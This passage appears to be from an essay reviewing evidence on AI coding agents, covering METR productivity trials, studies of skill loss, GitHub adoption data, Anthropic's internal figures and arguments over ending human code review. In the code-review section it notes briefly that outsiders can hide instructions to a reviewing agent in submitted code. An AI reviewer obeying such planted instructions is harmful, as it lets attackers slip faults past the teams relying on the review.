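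The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. Taken at face value, the estimates for returning developers mean that a task needing 100 hours without AI took 119 hours with early-2025 tools and 82 hours with late-2025 tools.

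Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part because the trial would have made them do half of their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which also discouraged participation. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

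This can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour each on seven of them and eight hours each on the other three, for a total of 31 of 100 hours. If she submits only the first seven, the measured saving is 10%.

Other problems made the data worse. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Others wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so the finished work wasn't always comparable.

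METR (2026) thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That is reasonable, but assumes developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial showed how wrong they can be. A developer may hold back a task from the study because AI would save her days, or because she finds the work tedious.

*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody is likely to repeat these measurements now that AI tools are so widespread. Developers' refusal to take part is still some evidence that they prefer working with AI. One developer compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. People who feel that way are unlikely to go back to writing everything by hand, regardless of how AI affects their measured speed.

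### Comparing two models instead

Researchers can avoid the problem by giving everyone AI and varying which model they get. METR tried this in a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published on 30 November. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new examples). People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

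With this design, nobody has to work without AI or can hold back the tasks on which it helps most. But the speedup of 1.8 measures how much a newer model helps a person. The future of engineers depends more on how much a person improves the result, and measuring that requires a comparison with the same model working on the script alone. If Fable 5 did just as well alone, the person's 4.4 hours would have been wasted, but her help would be very valuable if the model got stuck on a mistake that she would have noticed in ten minutes.

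People may add little to this kind of work, since Claude alone did far better in Anthropic's similar test than a skilled person would in a day. The two tests used different programs, so their results can't be combined to estimate how much the person contributed. The task also left little room for the judgement that the user with taste is supposed to contribute, because METR had already chosen the goal and running time is easy to measure.

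### Learning with and without an assistant

Some of the critics' worries about lost skill are easier to test, because researchers can give developers an exam. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examines whether developers who use AI for unfamiliar work learn less from that work. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research in its fellowship programme, so the company published a result that is unfavourable to its own product.

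For *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), Anthropic recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. The refund program needs this technique because it has to wait for the bank's reply without holding up other customers. The paper describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years.

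Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One printed a message every second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled any that were missing. Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked.

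Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It tested whether they could find errors in code, explain what code did, and understand the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code because AI can easily correct faulty syntax, and they were mainly interested in the skills people need to supervise AI.

Participants who used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary between people. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The gap appeared at every level of experience and was widest on the debugging questions.

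The assistant didn't clearly save time either. People who had it finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Shen and Tamkin had expected a larger speedup, because an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues had found that developers finished a set task 55.5% faster with GitHub Copilot. Screen recordings helped explain the result, showing that some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

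The recordings also suggest why people without AI learned more. They made more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the AI group) and had to fix them on their own. Some of these errors taught them how Trio works. For example, one common warning appears when a program sets up an operation but never waits for it to run, and waiting for operations is one of the ideas the library is built on. Many people in the AI group never saw this warning because their programs worked the first time.

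### How people used the assistant

The average hides large differences within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin sorted the participants into six patterns of use:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
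| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The average, weighted by group size, was about 69% for people in the last three rows, roughly the same as for those who had no AI, and about 33% for people in the first three rows. On these figures, using the assistant did not harm people who also used it to understand the code.

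Participants were not randomly assigned to these patterns, though, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. They might have scored well however they used the assistant. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people.

Some participants pasted the assistant's code into their program, while others typed it out by hand. Those who typed it took longer but scored no better on the quiz. This result fits the view that engineers develop judgement by working out how systems behave and why they fail, and that they lose little by giving up the typing.

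The third row of the table is more worrying for anyone who checks only results. These people repeatedly ran their code, saw that something was wrong and asked the assistant to fix it. They were the slowest and learned the least. A user with taste would do much the same if their refund feature failed, although a current agent would probably need fewer attempts.

The experiment has clear limits. Participants took the quiz right after the task, so it didn't measure how much they would remember a month later. They earned a flat fee and had no reason to care about Trio afterwards. They also used an earlier-generation chat assistant, and Anthropic expects agents, which require even less from the user, to affect learning more.

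A defender of the "user with taste" forecast could accept the result in full and argue that if agents handle Trio, people don't need to know it, just as most programmers don't know how their compiler works. Shen and Tamkin measured how much people understood, but not whether misunderstanding led to worse software. A more direct test would be to give both groups a program in which an agent had planted a fault like the double refund, and count how many people found it before release.

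### Other trials on learning

Trials outside programming have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes a trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

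In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved performance at first but lowered it by about 0.42 standard deviations once people had to work without it. The drop was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an essay-writing trial by Fan and colleagues, ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference to what the 117 participants learned.

The same division between asking for explanations and asking for answers recurs across studies, which makes it more credible than if the evidence came from only 24 programmers. But in these trials, too, people chose how to use the assistant, so the pattern could partly reflect differences between the participants.

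In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of asking AI for help, and then alone again. In the final round, those who had asked for help correctly solved 3.42 puzzles a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. Some of that gap may reflect initial ability, since people who are bad at puzzles may be more likely to ask for help, so the researchers also built a statistical model to separate initial ability from learning. The clearest finding was that people's scores while they had AI systematically overestimated how well they would do without it. A manager who judges a junior engineer by the features she delivers with an agent could similarly overestimate what she can do without one.

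These trials mostly involve people learning a skill, so they provide less evidence about Bainbridge's worry that experts lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin's participants worked for about an hour, and Contractor and Reyes tested people again after a week, but an engineer who stops reading code may lose her intuition for it over several years.

### Does expertise make a better supervisor?

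Shen and Tamkin cite studies of call centres, consulting, legal work and writing in which AI helped less skilled workers most. Research on code completion found the same among programmers. Taken alone, these results suggest that expertise matters less when AI is available, because it supplies some of what novices lack.

The exception they cite is closer to the situation of the user with taste. Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an assistant based on GPT-4 that offered business advice. Owners who were already doing well improved their results, while those doing badly did worse.

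One possible explanation is that the better owners could tell which advice to ignore. A call-centre worker can usually just follow a good suggestion, but an owner has to decide whether an idea suits her shop, and nobody tells her whether she was right. If that explanation is right, expertise matters most where the AI's advice is plausible but often wrong. But the owners' expertise was in running a business, and they didn't need to know how GPT-4 worked. The result therefore supports the idea that people should keep product taste, but it doesn't show that they also need technical taste.

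In another experiment that Shen and Tamkin cite, Wiles and colleagues gave AI to consultants with no technical background. The consultants could do data-science tasks with the AI, but not after they lost access to it. The researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. That may be good enough for consultants who will always have the tool, but they may struggle to notice its mistakes if they can't do the analysis themselves. The experiment, as Shen and Tamkin describe it, doesn't show whether this happens.

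### What technical workers report

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, and they give much larger estimates of how much AI helps. In *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, METR asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When METR asked instead about the value of the work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times as much, depending on the wording.

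AI can speed up tasks by more than it raises the value of people's work, because people take on different tasks once AI makes them easy. Suppose an engineer has an agent build a page of refund statistics in one hour, which would have taken her ten hours by hand. She did the task ten times as fast, but she would never have spent ten hours on it, because the page was worth only about two hours of her usual work to her. So she only doubled the value of what she produced in that hour. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* therefore separates the speedup on tasks people did before AI, the speedup on tasks they do now, and the change in value.

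Even the lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the first trial.

Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable by March 2025. At that time, METR's first trial was finding that experienced developers were slower with AI. The survey covered different people and asked about value, not time, so both findings could be correct, but the contrast is a reason for caution.

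Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to its survey, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Respondents also gave inconsistent answers to questions that METR had designed to be nearly equivalent.

A researcher at METR tried to avoid self-reports by analysing 5,305 Claude Code sessions that seven colleagues had run in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work by hand. Dividing these estimates by the time the colleagues spent gave savings of 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound. The sessions excluded work done without Claude Code, and when colleagues estimated their own savings for a few days, every estimate was lower than the model's.

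Amdahl's law also applies here. A developer who spends half the day in meetings and starts coding four times as fast gets only 1.6 times as much done, because each project still needs as many hours of meetings.

In the analysis, the colleague with the largest savings averaged more than two main agents running at once, while the others usually averaged between one and one and a half. METR's first two trials had developers do one task at a time, so they may have understated the gain for people who run several agents in parallel.

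### Anthropic's engineers and a vendor's survey

Anthropic's 2025 survey asked 132 of its own engineers and researchers what they did with Claude and how much faster it made them. They reported that 27% of the work they did with its help would not otherwise have been done. The METR analysis found something similar on a very small scale, as one colleague would have skipped about half of eight pull requests without AI.

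This matters for jobs because, if a quarter of the work done with agents is new, a company is using some of its extra capacity to build more, as the optimists about demand expect. How much it gains depends on the value of the new work, which may be low because people tend to skip the least valuable work first. METR also suspects that Anthropic's staff judge their speedup by the tasks they do now, which would inflate their estimates, as in the example of the page of refund statistics.

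Some of Anthropic's engineers also worried about losing technical skills. A survey can't show whether they have lost any, but their worry is worth taking seriously because they use agents every day and work for the company that makes them.

In a more recent survey, the research firm Coleman Parkes found that agents had sped up the writing of code but moved the main bottleneck to debugging, comprehension and maintenance, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of software failures, commissioned the survey and benefits if customers believe that debugging is the problem.

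The finding is still plausible. The weak-link model predicts it when code becomes easy to produce but human effort remains scarce, and Anthropic's staff also ran short of attention for reading what their agents produced. The claim about failure rates needs different evidence, because people's impressions of how often software fails could be as far off as the estimates that the developers in METR's study made of their own speed. A company could compare its failure records from before and after it adopted agents.

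### What people can judge about themselves

The developers in METR's study may have misjudged their speed because AI made the work feel easier. Shen and Tamkin's participants rated the programming task as easier when they had the assistant, although they weren't reliably faster. If people take less effort to mean less time, they will overestimate their speed whenever a tool makes work easier. The error would persist with experience, since developers rarely time themselves doing the same task with and without AI.

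People can report what they do and want more reliably. They know which tools they use, whether they still read the code, and which tasks they would refuse to do by hand. The median respondent in METR's survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence of productivity, partly because employers receive most of the benefit, but it suggests how attached people have become to the tools.

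Learning seems to fall somewhere in between. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who had used AI correctly said they had learned less. Some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they had just taken a quiz that exposed those gaps. An engineer who checks only a program's behaviour takes no such quiz, so she may think she understands the refund system until an agent asks her to choose between two ways of repairing it.

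## Records from GitHub and AI companies: how much more software ships

Developers often misjudge how much faster AI makes them, but their work leaves records. GitHub, where most open-source programmers keep their code, stores the date and author of every change. Demirer and colleagues used these records to follow more than 100,000 developers before and after they adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2025. They measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, to see how much of the extra code became finished software.

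### Pairing each adopter with someone from a year earlier

The study compares autocomplete, interactive agents that work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that return later with a pull request. Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's subscription and usage data for GitHub Copilot to find out when each developer started using these tools. They also looked for traces of the tools in public code, such as an instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session.

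Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier and had submitted a pull request on the matching date. The estimated effect is how much more the adopter's output grew than her partner's. They chose this design because people often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison, and because many apparent non-adopters in the same months were probably using AI privately. They preferred the figures for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because many developers had a burst of experimentation in the first weeks.

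They then tried the same method on two tools that don't use AI. If the measured gains came only from developers adopting tools just before they got busy, these tools would seem to raise output just as much. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, settled at 23% more commits (saved sets of related changes, usually smaller than pull requests), compared with 109% more for interactive agents. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so 23% is probably the most that busy periods could have added to the estimate for commits.

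### Seventeen times the code, 1.3 times the releases

The gains shrink towards the end of the process. A repository is a project's store of code, and the table counts how many different ones a developer worked on.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
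| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Repositories | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | 1.3 times |

The last column adds the three gains to the developer's original output. The researchers didn't observe anyone going from no AI to all three tools. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed in 2022, and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025. The release figure leaves out autonomous agents because they couldn't publish releases themselves, so 1.3 is the original output plus 10% and 20%.

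The 20% estimate for interactive agents covers tools with very different results. People who adopted Claude Code published 29% more releases, while the estimates for Codex and Copilot's interactive agent were close to zero. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code was the better tool or attracted developers who could make better use of it.

The figures are averages of each developer's percentage change, which gives people who write little code as much weight as full-time professionals. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by 11%. This weighting matters because interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. For an employer deciding how many professionals to hire, the 62% figure is probably more relevant.

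Agents also tend to write wordier code than people do, which inflates line counts. That can't explain why pull requests rose by 65% and releases by only 20%, since each pull request counts as one regardless of length. But releases can undercount output. A team that releases once a month may use agents to put four new features into each release instead of two, and its release count won't change. Many websites go live without a formal GitHub release. The study also had to leave out developers who hadn't published a release in the weeks before adoption, so it missed anyone who finished their first program because of an agent. The true increase in finished software could therefore be well above 30%.

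### Where the elasticity of 0.25 comes from

One parameter of the weak-link model is how easily plentiful code can make up for scarce human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimated it from autocomplete alone because autocomplete helps only with typing, so any gain at later stages must have come from having more code to work with. Interactive and autonomous agents help at several stages, which makes their effects hard to separate.

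The researchers applied the weak-link formula from one stage to the next, holding human effort fixed, and found that an elasticity of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the previous stage's output best matched the results. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives 1.55 times as many files. Putting 1.55 back in gives 1.30 times as many commits, and three more rounds give 1.09 times as many releases. The observed figures were close, at 1.51, 1.36 and 1.10. But the researchers chose two numbers to match only five observations, and they assumed that every stage works the same way. They describe the result as suggestive.

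On these numbers, the gain from faster typing had almost reached its limit in 2022. The formula gives 1.09 times as many releases with autocomplete, and 1.095 times as many with unlimited code.

Yet interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's limit for a tool that only supplies code. Demirer and colleagues found that the model also underpredicted files, commits and pull requests for these agents. They attribute this to agents also helping with later work, such as by summarising changes for the person who has to approve them. The elasticity of 0.25 therefore describes how developers turned extra typing into software in 2022, and we can't infer from it how much human effort the later stages will need once agents can do part of them.

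### More apps, but no more use

A release on GitHub may never reach a customer, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new apps in four online stores. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 a month. New releases on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

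Total use of new apps didn't rise. The combined ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat on the Apple and Google stores and continued to fall on Chrome's. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

One hopeful explanation is that people were switching to small apps that suited them better. Someone who replaces a general diary app with one for beekeepers is better off, though she uses no more software than before. Demirer and colleagues go too far in saying that the growing share of apps without an audience rules this out, because the number of apps that find one can still rise. When 79% of apps fail to find an audience, 21 in every 100 succeed. If the failure rate rises to 86% but the number of apps doubles, 28 succeed for every 21 that did before.

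The flat totals give some reason to doubt that cheaper software will create jobs by increasing demand. They are weaker evidence about business software, which the study doesn't cover and where demand probably has more room to grow. Ratings and downloads also don't measure how much people value an app or would pay for it.

New apps may also need more than three months to find users, or users may not hear about them because so many appear at once. If users' attention is scarce, the shortage could last indefinitely without creating work for engineers, because app makers would need a better way to reach customers and another programmer wouldn't help much.

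### What gets thrown away, and what gets through

Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, offers a closer look by linking what the agent wrote to what the developer eventually committed. About 60% of the agents' code made it into those commits.

Some of the missing 40% was useful. A developer may ask for two versions of a refund screen and keep one, or use a temporary script to find a fault and then delete it. Still, the figure is a reason not to count everything an agent generates as output. The users in *SWE-chat* were often particular about what they wanted and how the agent should do it, and they typically made several rounds of requests. In most sessions, the agent wrote either all of the code or none of it.

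Vibe-coded work, where people left the coding to the agent, had about 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per committed line as code people wrote themselves, and 3.2 times as many as code they wrote together with an agent. These ratios suggest that jointly written code had only about 1.2 times as many per line as human code. At the vibe-coded rate, someone who commits five times as many lines as she used to write herself would add about 19 times as many vulnerabilities.

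This fits the critics' view that people catch faults when they work closely with the code. It isn't proof, because developers chose how to work in each session. Those who vibe-code may know less about security, or may be making prototypes that nobody will attack. The dataset also dates from April 2026 or earlier, before the current generation of models. In a fairer test, researchers would give the same tasks to the same developers and decide at random whether they read the code.

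### Anthropic's eightfold increase

Most developers in the GitHub study adopted agents in 2025, and the newest models in its adoption data are Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's own figures cover a slightly later period, and the company uses agents far more heavily than the study's developers do.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders had given a figure of 90% or more, which included scripts and experiments. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was constant from 2021 to 2024. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024.

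Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, and the GitHub study suggests by how much. In that study, interactive agents multiplied lines of code by 8.4, while pull requests rose by 65% and releases by 20%. Anthropic's engineers probably turn more of their code into finished work, since they have newer models and work at a company that has reorganised itself around agents. But Anthropic hasn't said how many more features or products it ships per engineer.

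Some of the extra code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The time saved probably overstates the value of the work, as it did with the page of refund statistics.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded from the eightfold increase in code that coding agents alone must have at least doubled a researcher's total output, whichever standard economic model he used (Kwa 2026). This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as the lines people wrote before 2025, which is doubtful because agents tend to write wordy code. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with him.

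Staff gave higher estimates. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers had reported a median of two times with Opus 4.6 in February. That same month, Amodei guessed that coding models were speeding up the company's work by 15% to 20% overall. According to Todd, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, thinks the fourfold reports reflect a true gain of around 1.6 times.

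### What counts as success

Anthropic's 76% success rate on open-ended tasks is the share of sessions in which, according to a Claude judge, the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little background, and Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours. A person would normally need two or three days.

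A crash is easy to judge because it's clear whether the jobs run again. The measure is less reliable when a fault shows up only later. If an engineer asked for a refund feature, saw one refund work and closed the session, the judge would probably record a success, even if the program later paid someone twice. The success rate could also rise partly because users come to trust the agent, stop checking its work and so correct it less often.

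The company has other evidence that the improvement is real, including its staff's view that Claude's code is now about as easy to build on as their own. A better measure would be how much of each piece of work needed repair over the next several months.

### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, a measure that longer code can't inflate. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal performance data on released and unreleased models, along with computing power, staffing and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

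METR measured the roughly doubled pace with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the trend otherwise unchanged, but the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely.

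Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if they include models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

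*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, notes that METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks. The figure doesn't mean that Anthropic ships twice as many products, or that its models are improving twice as fast at judging what customers want. Agents improve fastest at the kind of work benchmarks test, so the company's overall progress may have sped up less.

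If METR is right, though, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues. Anthropic's models improve partly because it trains them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If computing power kept growing at its old pace, better methods had to arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery requires four times the labour, and tripling it requires nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when everyone works faster, so Cotra estimates about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff now informally report about twelve times.

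Most of that tenfold gain comes from squaring an uncertain number. If discoveries were arriving only 1.4 times as fast, researchers would need to be about twice as productive, before allowing for the loss of easy ideas. Cotra also assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and experiments, which puts no ceiling on the gain from extra labour. At an elasticity of 0.25 with equal weights, the 26% ceiling from the weak-link example would apply to the rate of discovery, and most of the acceleration METR found would have to come from something other than extra labour. Labour and experiments are different inputs from code and review, so the two elasticities don't have to match, but the comparison shows the risk of applying the 2022 GitHub estimate to a company that has rebuilt its work around agents.

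### A lasting limit or a delay?

In the GitHub data, human effort limited how much software shipped, and code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic too. These observations fit three different futures. The bottlenecks may ease once companies have had time to reorganise, they may ease only when agents get better at the later stages of development, or people may remain necessary at those stages however good agents become.

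The GitHub study offers some evidence on whether practice or better models mattered more. If developers mainly needed practice, their output should have kept rising after they adopted a tool, even if the tool stayed the same. Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Copilot's autocomplete soon after its launch in mid-2022, before its model had changed. These developers' commits spiked at first but didn't increase any further. Early users of Claude Code produced many more commits once Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. So better models seem to have mattered more than practice. But autocomplete takes little learning, and 30 weeks may be too short for a company to change how it approves and releases software.

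Commits are also an early stage, and they may be becoming less useful as a measure. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about a billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of 14 billion a year. Nothing in the app stores grew nearly that much. Researchers could test whether the later stages are catching up by following the same early users of Claude Code through 2026 to see whether their releases jump with each new model, as their commits did.

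Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is evidence against a fixed human limit, at least in AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The company told METR that it made its redactions to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

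Records of human hours and failures would help more than further counts of code. A fall in human hours per release could mean that agents have taken over the checking, or that people have stopped doing it properly. Failure records would show which. Suppose a payment company halved the time its people spent checking each change. If it refunded no more customers by mistake than before, human checking no longer limited how much it could release, as it had seemed to. If mistakes doubled, customers were dealing with errors that more careful checking could have caught.

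Companies could test this directly. One that releases hundreds of changes a week could choose some at random for an engineer to read, leave the rest to an agent's review, and compare the faults and repairs over the following year. It would have to exclude changes that could do serious harm, which is also where an engineer's judgement may matter most. If the engineers' reviews prevented failures, the company could repeat the test with each new model to see whether the benefit was shrinking. Anthropic is well placed to run this experiment because it already has agents review every change and keeps records of the bugs that get through.

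## Case reports: projects whose code people largely stopped reading

Several teams have built large programs that nobody read line by line. Whether that was reckless depends partly on what people used to achieve by reading code.

### What reviewers comment on

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 paper by Bird and Bacchelli, studied developers at Microsoft. Of the 873 who answered the survey, 44% said finding defects was their main reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified were about defects. Twice as many suggested improvements, such as making the code easier to read. In others, reviewers asked why the author had made a change, shared context or pointed a colleague to something worth learning.

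The 14% is a poor measure of how well review prevents failures, because one comment about a lost bank reply could matter more than a hundred about variable names. However, most of the defects reviewers found were simple logic errors. Developers said finding defects required a better understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, and some admitted that in unfamiliar code they looked only for obvious bugs. An engineer who reads an agent's pull request without knowing the surrounding program may therefore catch very little.

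### The case for ending routine review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents now meet every goal of code review at lower cost than people, so companies should stop requiring a human reviewer for most changes. It takes four goals from Bird and Bacchelli: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. The essay relies on earlier studies and adds no new data.

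The argument is strongest for code style. Automatic tools have long corrected code layout, and agents can also enforce looser conventions, such as using consistent names.

Monperrus argues that human reviewers set a low standard for catching defects. He cites the conclusion of a 2015 Microsoft paper that reviews rarely catch deep logic errors. An agent can read the whole file, its history and every test, while a person often sees only the changed lines. But in the studies he cites on the quality of AI reviews, which date from 2022 and 2023, AI only did about as well as people, and that is a weak result if people miss deep errors. Today's agents are far better than the systems in those studies, so newer evidence is more useful.

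Agents that review other agents' code may also miss the same faults as the agents that wrote it. Monperrus suggests using several reviewers built on different models. If three reviewers each miss 30% of faults independently, only 2.7% of faults will get past all three. If they tend to miss the same faults, the figure could stay close to 30%. Outsiders can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code they submit, and Monperrus acknowledges nobody has a complete defence against this.

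Agents alone only partly meet the goal of passing on knowledge. An agent can explain each change in more detail than a busy colleague would, but people learn from the explanation only if they read it. Monperrus accepts that teams would lose some of the informal conversations in which colleagues learn from one another. To make up for this, he recommends mentoring and pair programming, in which two people work on code together, though both take up people's time.

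Monperrus does not make a separate case for team awareness. An agent could send everyone a summary each morning, but Anthropic's staff already can't keep up with what their agents write. Teams may need less awareness if agents also make the next change, but someone would still have to notice that one group was extending the refund period to 90 days while another was cutting it to 30.

His point about capacity is harder to answer. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review. If the amount of code grew eightfold, as it did per engineer at Anthropic, reading it all at the same pace would take 80% to 120% of their time. Monperrus expects reviewers under that pressure to approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. This is plausible, but he cites the same 2015 paper for it, which was written long before coding agents existed.

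He would still have people approve high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and changes that depend on requirements no agent has seen. The last exception is hard to apply. In the payment service, a change to how refunds are resent looks like a routine fix, and only someone who knows that the bank keeps references for just 24 hours would realise that a person should approve it.

### What Anthropic's reviewer catches

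*The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026) reports newer figures from Anthropic, where an automated Claude reviewer runs on nearly every pull request. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers mark less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as wrong, though they may ignore some wrong findings without marking them. Only a person can approve a change.

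Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is good evidence for adding an AI reviewer, but it doesn't show that the AI could replace people. Suppose a team writes 100 bugs, its engineers catch 90, and the AI would catch a third of the other ten. With both reviewing, about seven bugs get through. With the AI alone, the number depends on how many of the engineers' 90 it would also catch, which is unknown because Anthropic's analysis looked only at bugs that had already got through. To find out, the company would have to run the reviewer on bugs that people had caught and count how many it missed.

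About two-thirds of those bugs would still have got through review, no matter who read the code. Osmani guesses that code that fails in production often looks fine in review. For example, a line that resends a refund after ten seconds looks sensible unless the reader knows how the bank handles the repeated request.

### Osmani's two costs

In his earlier essay on agentic engineering, Osmani told engineers to review every change. By September 2026 he no longer thought a person had to read every line, though he still wanted every change to get some form of review and a person to be responsible for deciding to release it. He expects people in every industry to eventually stop reading most of their code. How soon depends on how much effort it takes to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Osmani helps build a tool that writes code, and he says he isn't neutral.

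By this rule, nobody needs to read the code behind a new colour for the refund button, because the team can check the colour at a glance and restore the old one in a minute. The code that resends refunds is a bad candidate for going unread, because lost replies are rare and customers may spend the extra money before anyone notices. But a team can make mistakes easier to detect and undo with safeguards such as a nightly comparison with the bank's records and a daily cap on refunds.

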